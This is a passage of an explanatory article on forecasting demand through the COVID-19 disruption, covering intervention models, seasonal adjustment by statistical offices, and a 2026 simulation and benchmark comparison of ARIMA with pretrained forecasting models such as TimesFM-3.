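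Later recoveries also differed between countries. *Modeling of the COVID-19 impact on air passenger traffic* (2024) compares actual traffic with seasonal ARIMA forecasts based on 2010–2019 data. Traffic recovered substantially in the United States and Europe by the end of 2022. In China, where Meng and colleagues had expected the mildest effect in 2020, traffic fell sharply in 2021 and 2022 because of new outbreaks and strict controls.

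Intervention models are easier to use for measuring a past shock than for forecasting. Masena, Shongwe and Yeganeh (2024), in *Quantifying Loss to the Economy Using Interrupted Time Series Models*, estimated that South African retailers lost 87.8 billion rand in sales between March and October 2020. They tried three ways of setting the indicator's monthly values, and trial and error gave the closest fit. An analyst who can adjust the indicator every month can reproduce almost any fall, so the close fit is no evidence that the model could have forecast those months.

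### What statistical offices did

Statistical offices had to make these choices every month, in public. Many of them use X-13ARIMA-SEATS, a US Census Bureau program that removes seasonal patterns so that users can compare April with March. The program first fits a regression with ARIMA errors, including indicators for outliers and calendar effects, then extends the series with forecasts and estimates the seasonal pattern from the extended series. A shock without an outlier indicator can distort both steps. Scoop's *Update On COVID-19 And Seasonal Adjustment* describes how the program, without special treatment of the lockdown, attributed too much of its effect in New Zealand to the season and the trend.

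Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, issued its *Guidance on time series treatment in the context of the COVID-19 crisis* on 26 March 2020, before most of the affected data existed. It recommends forecasting the crisis month from earlier data and comparing the forecast with the actual value. Statistical offices should then mark the month as at least an additive outlier, and change this to a temporary change or level shift if later data support it. Offices that expect a lasting effect can use a level shift immediately. The guidance advises against marking the month as a seasonal outlier, which would imply a similar outbreak every year.

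Eurostat also warned that the full shape of the shock might be more complicated than any of the standard outlier types, and that statistical offices might have to revise their adjusted figures for many quarters. Starting with an additive outlier is sensible for seasonal adjustment because it keeps the shock out of the seasonal pattern, but it is a strong assumption for forecasting because it implies that demand will return to normal the next month.

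Ireland's Central Statistics Office followed this approach. It fitted a (0,1,2)(0,1,1)12 model to retail trade up to October 2020, with level shifts down in April, up in May and up again in June. The shifts' t-statistics (estimates divided by standard errors) were −17.6, 8.2 and 11.7. From June, sales stayed above their pre-pandemic level. According to *Seasonal adjustment of Irish official statistics during the COVID-19 crisis*, the office first tested each new month as an additive outlier and reconsidered it when the next figure arrived.

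Irish new car registrations recovered gradually from May to September, and a curved ramp described this recovery better than five separate level shifts. For quarterly construction, either a temporary change in the second quarter or a level shift followed by an additive outlier in the third could explain the data. Statisticians chose the temporary change because it was simpler and agreed with other information, and planned to review this choice a quarter later.

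The offices also accepted weaker statistical evidence than usual. When X-13ARIMA-SEATS searches for outliers automatically, it normally marks a month only if its t-statistic is about 4 or more. The threshold is this high because the program tests every month, and in a series of 150 ordinary months a threshold of 2 would wrongly mark about seven. In 2020 the Irish statisticians knew when the shock had happened, so they tested only those months and used a threshold of about 2.

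The Census Bureau made a similar change for American retail and wholesale data from March 2020. Its *COVID-19's Effect on the January 2021 Advance Economic Indicators Report* (2021) explains that the bureau used the lower threshold only when it had independent evidence of an unusual month, such as press releases or conversations with companies. Without the lower threshold, the program would have treated part of the change in sales as seasonal and reported a smaller movement.

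### How well the models adapted

No method based only on past demand could have forecast April 2020 from data ending in 2019, so the error for that month does not show which method is better. A fairer comparison uses forecasts made after the fall in demand appears in the data.

Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar compared ARIMA and ETS forecasts of visitors to Australia, made a year ahead at the end of each year from 2019 to 2022. At the end of 2020, after nine months of closed borders, both models correctly forecast very few visitors for 2021. Visitor numbers had begun to rise slightly by the end of 2021, but both models produced fairly flat forecasts and missed the recovery of 2022. A year later both forecast further growth, and ETS was much closer to the actual figures because it adapted faster. They judged the forecasts from graphs, using one series and four starting points, so the comparison doesn't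 establish that ETS generally recovers better than ARIMA.

An intervention model with a level shift for the border closure and a ramp for the reopening predicted 2021 fairly well, but its forecasts for 2022 were particularly poor. Only three months of data, October to December 2021, were available to estimate the slope of the ramp, and the estimate was far too steep. An average of several methods did badly in both years. It combined forecasts of what would happen with forecasts of what would have happened without the pandemic.

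ARIMA did better with daily data. Through six lockdowns in 2020 and 2021, Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar forecast pedestrian numbers in central Melbourne for the next seven days, adding a week of data each time. The models adapted to most changes in level, taking a few weeks when the first lockdown began but only a day or two in later lockdowns. A model refitted every week can adjust much sooner than one that forecasts a whole year from December.

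Adding an indicator for lockdown days improved the Melbourne forecasts slightly, except around the first lockdown. Many people stayed at home before it began and were slow to return to the city afterwards. The indicator used the actual lockdown dates, which a forecaster might not have known a week ahead.

Models with economic variables also had difficulties. The US National Retail Federation based its sales forecasts on income, employment and past spending, which its *Monthly Economic Review* (2021) describes as having gone "virtually off the charts both up and down". In Britain, an econometric model forecast a large rise in unemployment during the first lockdown, but the rise did not appear at first. *Robust Forecasting during Covid-19* (Castle, 2021) explains that government policy held measured unemployment down and broke the relationships on which the model relied.

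### Shorter windows and expert judgement

Another way to adapt is to estimate the model only from data after the break. This removes outdated observations but leaves fewer to work with. Suppose a forecaster estimates the current level of sales by averaging n values, of which m come from before the break. If the level has changed by Δ and the values have independent random variation with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of the average is

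(mΔ/n)² + σ²/n

If σ = 10 and there are four weeks of sales since the break, using only those weeks gives a typical error of 5. Adding the four weeks before the break raises the error to 10.6 if the level changed by 20, but lowers it to 4.1 if the level changed by only 4. Discarding old data therefore makes sense after a large break but can increase the error after a small one.

Seasonal models need longer windows. The airline model uses values from 13 months back, so with data starting in April 2020 its first usable difference is for May 2021. A forecaster can instead keep the seasonal pattern from before the pandemic and estimate only the level from recent data. Eurostat suggested that statistical offices do something similar for seasonal adjustment by projecting the old seasonal factors forward. This approach works only if the seasonal pattern hasn't changed.

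Forecasters can also adjust a model's output by judgement:

adjusted forecast = forecast without the pandemic × expected share of normal demand

If the pre-pandemic model forecasts 800,000 visitors and experts expect 30 per cent of normal travel, the adjusted forecast is 240,000. A range of expected shares gives a range of forecasts. *Teaching time series in our Covid affected era* describes how Australian researchers used a survey to forecast the recovery of international arrivals this way.

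Expert judgement had made little or no difference to accuracy in the M2 competition, but in 2020 experts knew things that the data on past arrivals did not show, such as a border closure or a government's announced reopening. They still had to guess how quickly travellers would return. If a firm records the statistical forecast and the experts' adjustment separately, it can check later which of them was wrong.

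### Using the pandemic years as data

Forecasters now have to decide how to handle data from 2020 and 2021. One option is to keep the data and add indicators for phases of the pandemic. *Slomads Rising* (2025) does this with the airline model, fitted to the average length of stays in US travel bookings from 2019 to 2024. The indicators lower the AIC by 4.4 points, a modest but statistically significant improvement (p = 0.015).

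A second option is to set the affected months to missing. The Kalman filter still forecasts each missing month, but with no observation to compare with the forecast, it leaves its estimates uncorrected, and the uncertainty grows until observations resume. The result is much the same as giving every missing month its own additive outlier.

To forecast visitors to Australia, Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar treated the 32 months from March 2020 to October 2022 as missing. The model then had only two observations after the gap, November and December 2022, to estimate the current level. Its forecasts for 2023 were much better than those for the previous three years, but its prediction intervals were too narrow. When they instead filled the gap with averages from earlier years, the intervals became even narrower because the software treated those averages as real data.

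Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar recommend an indicator when the disruption has a simple shape, and an adaptive method when its timing is unclear or demand may settle into a new pattern. Setting the disrupted data to missing suits forecasters who only need to predict the period after the disruption. They also see promise in giving the pandemic months a small weight, but most forecasting software doesn't allow this.

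Any method that removes the pandemic months is risky if demand has changed permanently. Retail sales volume in the European Union was 4.1 per cent higher in January 2022 than in February 2020, according to Eurostat's *Impact of Covid-19 crisis on retail trade*. Two years of ordinary growth could explain that difference, so it does not by itself show a break. Seasonal patterns may also have shifted. Whiting and Zhang, of the Australian Bureau of Statistics, refer to "mounting evidence of structural change in seasonal behaviour" and propose a new way to detect it. A forecaster needs several years of later data to tell a new seasonal pattern from a few unusual months.

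## ARIMA against pretrained networks: a 2026 test

After a disruption like the pandemic, a firm may have only two or three years of relevant data, which is too little to estimate a seasonal ARIMA model well. Pretrained forecasting models need no fitting to the firm's own data because their developers have trained them on many other series. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) compared one of the newest, Google's TimesFM-3, with ARIMA and other standard methods on 7,200 simulated series. TimesFM-3 avoided the large failures that automatic ARIMA sometimes had, but ARIMA was clearly more accurate on seasonal ARIMA data when at least four years of history were available. On real series, the two were about equally accurate.

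### How a pretrained model forecasts

A pretrained forecasting model is a neural network with millions of adjustable weights. Developers train it on series from many fields. They feed the first part of each series into the network, compare its forecast with the values that followed, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network forecasts a new series from the past values a user supplies. Developers call this zero-shot forecasting.

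Most current models forecast quantiles, and many developers train them with a measure called the pinball loss. For an actual value y and a forecast f of the quantile q, the loss is

q × (y − f) if y is above f, and (1 − q) × (f − y) if y is below f

If the forecast of the 90 per cent quantile is 100, an actual value of 110 gives a loss of 9, while an actual value of 90 gives a loss of only 1. The average loss is lowest when 90 per cent of outcomes fall below the forecast.

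Sen and Zhou (2024), in *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting*, described the first TimesFM, which Google had trained on 100 billion values. Jain and Sen (2026), in *TimesFM-3*, announced the current version on 31 August 2026. It has 330 million weights, and its training data contain more than a trillion values, including Wikipedia page views, Google search trends and artificial series. It forecasts in four steps:

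1. It rescales the series and cuts it into patches of 32 consecutive values.
2. It converts each patch into a list of 1,280 numbers.
3. Twenty layers of a calculation called attention update these lists, combining information from earlier patches and from any related series the user supplies.
4. It calculates nine quantiles for each future period, from 10 to 90 per cent. The median is the point forecast.

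Two years of monthly data fill only three-quarters of one patch, so a forecast from them depends heavily on what the network learned from other series.

### Test series in the training data

A pretrained model can score well on a public data set because its training data included the same series. Ebrahim and colleagues cite *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), which found that only about 6 per cent of the 401 data sets used to evaluate 22 pretrained models were absent from every model's training data. It also found that an overlap of 0.1 per cent could change the MAPE by 8 to 29 percentage points. A data set used to train one model may still be new to another, so tests on the other 94 per cent are not all invalid, but a reader has to check each combination of model and data set.

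A software guide tested pretrained models on electricity demand in Victoria in the last two months of 2014, but a widely used training collection contains that year's demand twice. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on 2024, which the collection does not cover. The average error of TimesFM-2.5, Google's previous model, rose from 188 to 477 megawatts. Part of the reason is that 2024 was harder to forecast, since the error from repeating the previous day's demand also rose, from 331 to 615 megawatts. But TimesFM-2.5's error still rose as a share of that benchmark, from 57 to 78 per cent. Leakage is one possible explanation, though 2024 may also have been unusual in ways that the benchmark does not reflect.

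Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025), in *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models*, compared forecasts of New Zealand's economic growth from 1999 to 2024. One quarter ahead, the pretrained model Moirai had roughly half the typical error of ARIMA. They acknowledge that Moirai's training data may have included the same growth figures, so the result does not establish how well it would forecast future growth.

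### Nine known processes

Ebrahim and colleagues avoided this problem by generating new series from nine known processes. Five were ARIMA or exponential smoothing models, so a classical program could in principle find the correct equation. The sixth was an AR(1) with GARCH errors, and ARIMA can model its mean but not its changing variance. The last three produced a series with a single jump in level, growth that levels off, and demand with many zeros.

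Each series had 24, 48, 96 or 200 past values. The test used 200 series for each of 36 combinations of process and length, or 7,200 in total. All methods forecast the next 12 values. The classical methods were seasonal naive, Theta, ETS, automatic ARIMA and an average of the Theta, ETS and ARIMA forecasts. They received the correct seasonal period, while TimesFM-3 received only the past values. TimesFM-3's training data include artificial series, so it may have learned from similar processes, but the data cannot have included these particular series.

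The researchers fixed the processes, methods, accuracy measures and five hypotheses on 8 September 2026, before making any forecasts. They kept this protocol in their own archive, not a public registry, so outsiders cannot fully verify the timing. The protocol covered the 12-step simulation and one test on M4 data. They later added the worst-case ratios, the ARIMA models with known orders, the other pretrained models, the random parameters, the re-examination of series with many zeros and the 48-step forecasts. They also added the tests on the official M4 test period, the shortened M4 histories and the economic data for 2025–2026.

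The table shows how much higher or lower TimesFM-3's average MASE was than automatic ARIMA's. A negative number means TimesFM-3 was more accurate.

| Process | 24 values | 48 values | 96 values | 200 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | −5% | −2% | −1% | −1% |
| ARMA(1,1) | −2% | −4% | −4% | +1% |
| ARIMA(1,1,1) with drift | −12% | −9% | +2% | +2% |
| Seasonal ARIMA, (1,0,0)(1,1,0)12 | −42% | +28% | +27% | +31% |
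| Exponential smoothing with trend and season | −27% | +14% | +4% | +10% |
| Jump in level | +1% | −11% | −6% | +1% |
| Growth that levels off | +5% | −30% | −28% | −6% |
| Many zeros | −22% | −26% | −26% | −26% |
| AR(1) with GARCH errors | −4% | 0% | +1% | +1% |

Differences below about 6 per cent could easily be chance. In significance tests, TimesFM-3 beat ARIMA in 11 scenarios and lost in nine. ARIMA was the only classical method that TimesFM-3 did not clearly beat. The researchers had expected the average of three methods to be the hardest to beat, as the earlier competitions suggested. But TimesFM-3 won 27 of the 30 significant comparisons with the average, which did badly because Theta and ETS sometimes failed completely.

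### How badly each method can fail

To measure the risk of a bad failure, Ebrahim and colleagues divided each method's average MASE by that of the best method in the same scenario. A ratio of 2 means that the method's error was twice the best method's.

| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio | Worst ratio without two-year seasonal series |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
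| Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| ETS | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |

In a typical scenario, ARIMA came almost as close to the best method as TimesFM-3 did. ARIMA's worst result was much worse than TimesFM-3's, but it came from seasonal series with only 24 months of data. Without the two scenarios of this kind, ARIMA's worst ratio falls to 1.62.

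Of the five pretrained models tested, only TimesFM-3 had a low worst ratio. The other four had worst ratios between 2.18 (TimesFM-2.5) and 3.06 (Amazon's Chronos-Bolt), so they were at most slightly safer than ARIMA.

The researchers also drew the parameters of each process at random and, in some versions, added outliers or made the errors more extreme. TimesFM-3's worst ratio then rose to between 1.49 and 1.56, while the lowest among the classical methods was between 2.09 and 2.32. In another version, the classical programs no longer received the seasonal period and had to test for seasonality. ARIMA's worst ratio fell to 1.58, almost the same as TimesFM-3's 1.55, although ARIMA's forecasts had not improved.

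The ratio fell because ARIMA's best competitor changed. The seasonality test needs at least three years of data, so with 24 months the seasonal naive method became an ordinary naive forecast and its MASE rose from 1.09 to 4.26. ARIMA's MASE stayed at 2.30, and the best competitor was now TimesFM-3, at 1.45. Much of ARIMA's worst ratio therefore comes from comparing it with a simple rule that uses the correct seasonal period.

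### A correct model that cannot be estimated

The researchers had expected ARIMA or ETS to win wherever its equations were correct, and by the most on the shortest series. The opposite happened on series of 24 values, because the right kind of model does not help when there are too few data to choose and estimate it.

The problem is clearest for the seasonal ARIMA process. Its seasonal coefficient links each seasonal difference to the one 12 months earlier. Twenty-four months of data give only 12 seasonal differences, and no two of them are 12 months apart, so the data contain almost no information about this coefficient. Forty-eight months give 36 seasonal differences and 24 pairs that are 12 months apart.

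Automatic ARIMA chose a non-seasonal model for all 200 of the 24-month series. Its MASE was 2.28, compared with 1.32 for TimesFM-3 and 1.03 for the seasonal naive forecast, which takes a seasonal difference but estimates no coefficients. An analyst who knew the data were seasonal could therefore have avoided the failure by requiring a seasonal difference.

For series of 48 months or longer, the ARIMA models selected for this process were seasonal, and their errors were 21 to 24 per cent lower than TimesFM-3's. The table shows the same gap as a percentage of ARIMA's error, which makes it 27 to 31 per cent. Even the seasonal naive forecast was more accurate than TimesFM-3 on this process at every length. Giving TimesFM-3 the month of the year as an outside variable reduced its accuracy in seven of the eight seasonal scenarios.

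Choosing the orders from the data can also raise the error when a series has no seasonal pattern. Ebrahim and colleagues fitted ARIMA models with the true orders, so the software only had to estimate the coefficients. For the AR(1) with 24 values, the MASE was 1.35 for ARIMA with known orders, 1.42 for TimesFM-3 and 1.49 for automatic ARIMA. Across the three non-seasonal ARIMA processes, selecting the orders from 24 values raised the error by 9.9 to 13.9 per cent. With known orders, ARIMA beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of the 16 scenarios that used ARIMA processes. But a forecaster with real data never knows the true orders, and real series may not follow an ARIMA process.

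More data do not help when a method assumes the wrong kind of seasonality. Theta's MASE on the seasonal ARIMA process rose from 1.94 with 48 months of data to 4.16 with 200. Theta estimates one fixed seasonal pattern from the whole history, but the pattern in this process drifts, so older data make the estimate less accurate. One of ETS's failures came from the software. With 96 months, the Python program had a MASE of 2.41 and the R version 1.04, because the Python program had set one smoothing coefficient to a poor value.

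### Jumps, levelling growth, zeros and changing variance

In the series with a jump, the level changed by ten standard deviations 70 per cent of the way through the history. TimesFM-3's point forecasts were slightly better than ARIMA's at 48 and 96 values and about equal at the other lengths. Its advantage was larger for prediction intervals. The jump inflated the classical programs' estimates of the error variance, so their 80 per cent intervals contained 97 to nearly 100 per cent of outcomes. TimesFM-3's intervals were about half as wide and contained 83 to 89 per cent. The pandemic also inflated the refitted airline model's estimate of the error variance, which widened its intervals.

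Methods that extend a past trend have difficulty forecasting growth that levels off. TimesFM-3's errors were about 30 per cent lower than ARIMA's at both 48 and 96 values, but Theta was the most accurate method at 96 values, with a MASE of 0.82 against 0.96 for TimesFM-3 and 1.33 for ARIMA.

TimesFM-3's lead over ARIMA on demand with many zeros comes from the accuracy measure. About 70 per cent of the values were zero, and TimesFM-3 forecasts the median while ARIMA forecasts the mean. As in the M5 example, forecasting zero every time did well on absolute errors, with a lower MASE than TimesFM-3 at every length. On RMSSE, TimesFM-3 did worse than ARIMA, scoring 0.77 to 0.81 against 0.70 to 0.77. Using the average of its nine quantiles instead of the median lowered its RMSSE to between 0.69 and 0.76, about the same as forecasting the historical mean. The simulated demand was independent from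 one period to the next, which is the best case for such simple rules.

With GARCH errors, the two methods' point forecasts were equally accurate. ARIMA's 80 per cent intervals contained 76 per cent of outcomes, and TimesFM-3's contained 81 per cent. The changing variance probably explains little of ARIMA's shortfall, because ARIMA's intervals contained only 78 per cent of outcomes for the ordinary AR(1). These averages do not show whether TimesFM-3's intervals widen in turbulent periods.

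### Forecasting up to four years ahead

TimesFM-3 lost its worst-case advantage at longer horizons. The researchers generated the nine processes again and forecast 48 steps ahead. Excluding the growth process, ARIMA's worst ratio for steps 25 to 48 was 1.41, against 1.80 for TimesFM-3. TimesFM-3 was still slightly closer to the best method in the median scenario.

On the growth process with 200 past values, the series had already levelled off near 200 when the forecasts began, but all three pretrained models forecast a decline. By step 48, the average forecast had fallen to 128 for TimesFM-3, 98 for TimesFM-2.5 and 146 for Chronos-2. TimesFM-3's MASE over the 48 steps was 8.37, compared with 2.51 for ARIMA and 1.11 for the naive forecast. Someone planning factory capacity from TimesFM-3's forecast would expect demand to fall by more than a third when it was stable.

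### Real series from M4 and the American economy

The protocol's real-data test used 1,000 monthly series from M4, each with at least ten years of history and up to three starting points. The mean MASE was 0.914 for TimesFM-3, 0.923 for ARIMA and 0.907 for the average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA. Neither ARIMA nor the three-method average differed significantly from TimesFM-3.

For the official M4 test period alone, the researchers used the competition's combined score, on which Naive 2 scores 1 and lower is better. TimesFM-3 scored 0.862, compared with 0.868 for the average of three methods and 0.891 for ARIMA. FFORMA, the M4 runner-up in 2018, scored 0.831. The researchers could not rule out that the pretrained models had seen some M4 data during training.

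They then gave each method only the most recent part of every series. The table shows the MASE for the same test period. TiRex is another pretrained model.

| Method | Last 24 months | Last 48 months | Last 96 months | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| TiRex | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.949 | 0.916 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.979 | 0.939 |
| Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.929 |

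With two years of data, TimesFM-3's error was 11 per cent lower than ARIMA's, compared with a gap of 42 per cent on the simulated seasonal ARIMA series. With four years, the average of three classical methods was as good as the pretrained models.

The simulation results were no use for choosing a method for a particular series. Ebrahim and colleagues matched each M4 series with the ten simulated series most like it and used these to predict how TimesFM-3 would compare with ARIMA on that series. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.06.

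One test used 101 monthly series on the American economy, with January 2025 to June 2026 forecast from the preceding 20 years. TimesFM-3 could not have memorised these values, because its documented training data end in 2023. ARIMA had the lowest average MASE, 0.540, followed by TiRex and the average of three methods at 0.556. TimesFM-3 had 0.607, not significantly different from ARIMA. The medians were closer, at 0.411 for ARIMA and 0.426 for TimesFM-3, because a few large errors raised TimesFM-3's average. In some series it extended a recent movement too far, such as the fall in short-term interest rates in 2024. All the forecasts covered the same 18 months, and many economic series move together, so this test provides much less evidence than 101 independent series would.

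### Public leaderboards and other comparisons

Public leaderboards are more favourable to pretrained models. Meyer and colleagues, whose company develops the competing t0 models, compared released zero-shot models on three benchmarks in a report dated 22 September 2026. TimesFM-3 led on all three:

- On GIFT-Eval, which has 97 forecasting tasks, its MASE was 33 per cent below that of the seasonal naive forecast. IBM's Granite-PatchTST-FM and the larger t0 model were each about 31 per cent below.
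- On fev-bench, which has 100 tasks, many with outside variables, its quantile loss was 48.7 per cent below that of the seasonal naive forecast. Chronos-2 was second with 47.3 per cent.
- On TIME, whose data sets are new and independent of GIFT-Eval, it was just ahead of the largest Toto 2.0 model.

The ranking also depends on which entries count. IBM Research announced that its own models led GIFT-Eval among replicable entries without data leakage.

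Meyer and colleagues do not include ARIMA in their tables, but they describe traditional statistical systems as "systematically outperformed" on the wider leaderboards. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) gives a similar result from GIFT-Eval, where three pretrained models each had a lower quantile loss than every statistical method listed.

A model can beat the seasonal naive forecast by a wide margin and still barely beat ARIMA. On the official M4 test period, TimesFM-3's MASE was 29 per cent below the seasonal naive forecast's, and ARIMA's was 28 per cent below. The data probably explain much of the contrast with GIFT-Eval. GIFT-Eval's series range from yearly values to readings every few seconds, and the more frequent ones can have both daily and weekly patterns, which a single seasonal ARIMA model cannot combine.

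*When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026) compares methods on 30 data sets, including high-frequency series. The average MASE was 0.88 for a small version of Chronos-Bolt, 1.41 for the naive forecast and 1.64 for ARIMA. But of the four classical methods, ARIMA was best on 11 data sets, more than any other, while the naive forecast was best on seven. ARIMA's poor average therefore reflects some very large errors, like those in its worst simulation cases. Some of the comparison may favour Chronos-Bolt, because the data sets include M4 and Amazon trained the original Chronos models on the earlier part of the monthly M4 series.

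Some pretrained models can also use outside variables, an ability that Ebrahim and colleagues did not test on real data. Meyer and colleagues ran their smaller model with and without such variables. Adding the grid operator's forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output cut its loss on German electricity prices by 51 per cent. But the loss rose on 11 of the 30 tasks with known future variables, and it changed by less than 2 per cent for weekly and monthly M5 sales. An analyst using a regression with ARIMA errors can check whether a variable helps and leave it out if it does not, whereas the network has to discount an unhelpful variable without that check.

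### How reliable are the intervals?

Accuracy scores such as the pinball loss depend on both the central forecast and how well the forecast represents uncertainty, so Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured calibration separately in *Beyond Accuracy*. Forecasts of the 90 per cent quantile are well calibrated if 90 per cent of outcomes fall below them. On six data sets, including M5 sales and crime reports, five pretrained models were generally better calibrated than ARIMA. For most data sets, the average gap between a quantile's stated level and the actual share of outcomes below it was around 5 percentage points or less.

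ARIMA's intervals were usually too wide in this study, whereas its 95 per cent intervals were too narrow in the M1 and M3 data. The same model can have both problems if most errors are small and a few are extreme. A normal distribution then makes the central intervals too wide, while its 95 per cent interval still misses too many extreme values. Adler and colleagues measured intervals between 20 and 80 per cent, so they would find the first problem but not the second.

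They also found that pretrained models can become overconfident at long horizons if they feed their own forecasts back in as data. Models that forecast the whole period at once were better calibrated. In the simulation, TimesFM-3's 80 per cent intervals contained 80 to 83 per cent of outcomes on average at each length, but between 58 and 92 per cent in individual scenarios. On the M4 series, which are real data, the intervals contained only 76.5 per cent of outcomes.

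TimesFM-3's quantiles stop at 10 and 90 per cent, which limits its use in stock control and value at risk. It cannot directly supply a 95 per cent interval or the 1 per cent quantile that a bank needs. The smaller t0 model has a similar limit, but its published package hides this by returning the 90 per cent quantile when a user requests the 99 per cent quantile. On GIFT-Eval, only 89 per cent of outcomes fell below the returned value. A store that stocked to that level would run out about one day in ten instead of one in a hundred. Chronos-2 and the larger t0 model provide quantiles from 1 to 99 per cent.

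### Cost, licence and explanation

ARIMA was the slowest method in Ebrahim and colleagues' timing test on seasonal series with 96 values. It took 2.4 seconds per series on one processor core, compared with 0.05 seconds for TimesFM-3 using 12 processor threads and 0.009 seconds for Theta. At these speeds, forecasting 10,000 products would take about 6.6 hours with ARIMA and 8 minutes with TimesFM-3. Dividing the ARIMA work evenly among 12 cores would cut its time to about 33 minutes, which is acceptable for monthly forecasts. TimesFM-3 does not need a graphics card, but it uses about 1.3 gigabytes of memory.

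For a business, the licence may matter more than speed or accuracy. In September 2026, Google's published licence for the TimesFM-3 weights allowed only non-commercial use, and a firm needed a separate licence to use them in production. The weights of TimesFM-2.5, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2 can be used commercially, but their worst ratios in the simulation were 2.18, 3.06 and 2.75. A firm that uses one of them instead cannot count on TimesFM-3's resistance to large failures.

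ARIMA is also easier to explain and correct. When Company X's forecasts looked too high, statisticians could trace the problem to the logarithm and try another transformation. TimesFM-3's 330 million weights have no individual meaning, and Ebrahim and colleagues could not determine why the model forecast a decline for a series that had levelled off. A user can still compare its forecasts with recent values and a simple benchmark. That comparison would have exposed the error before anyone relied on the forecast.
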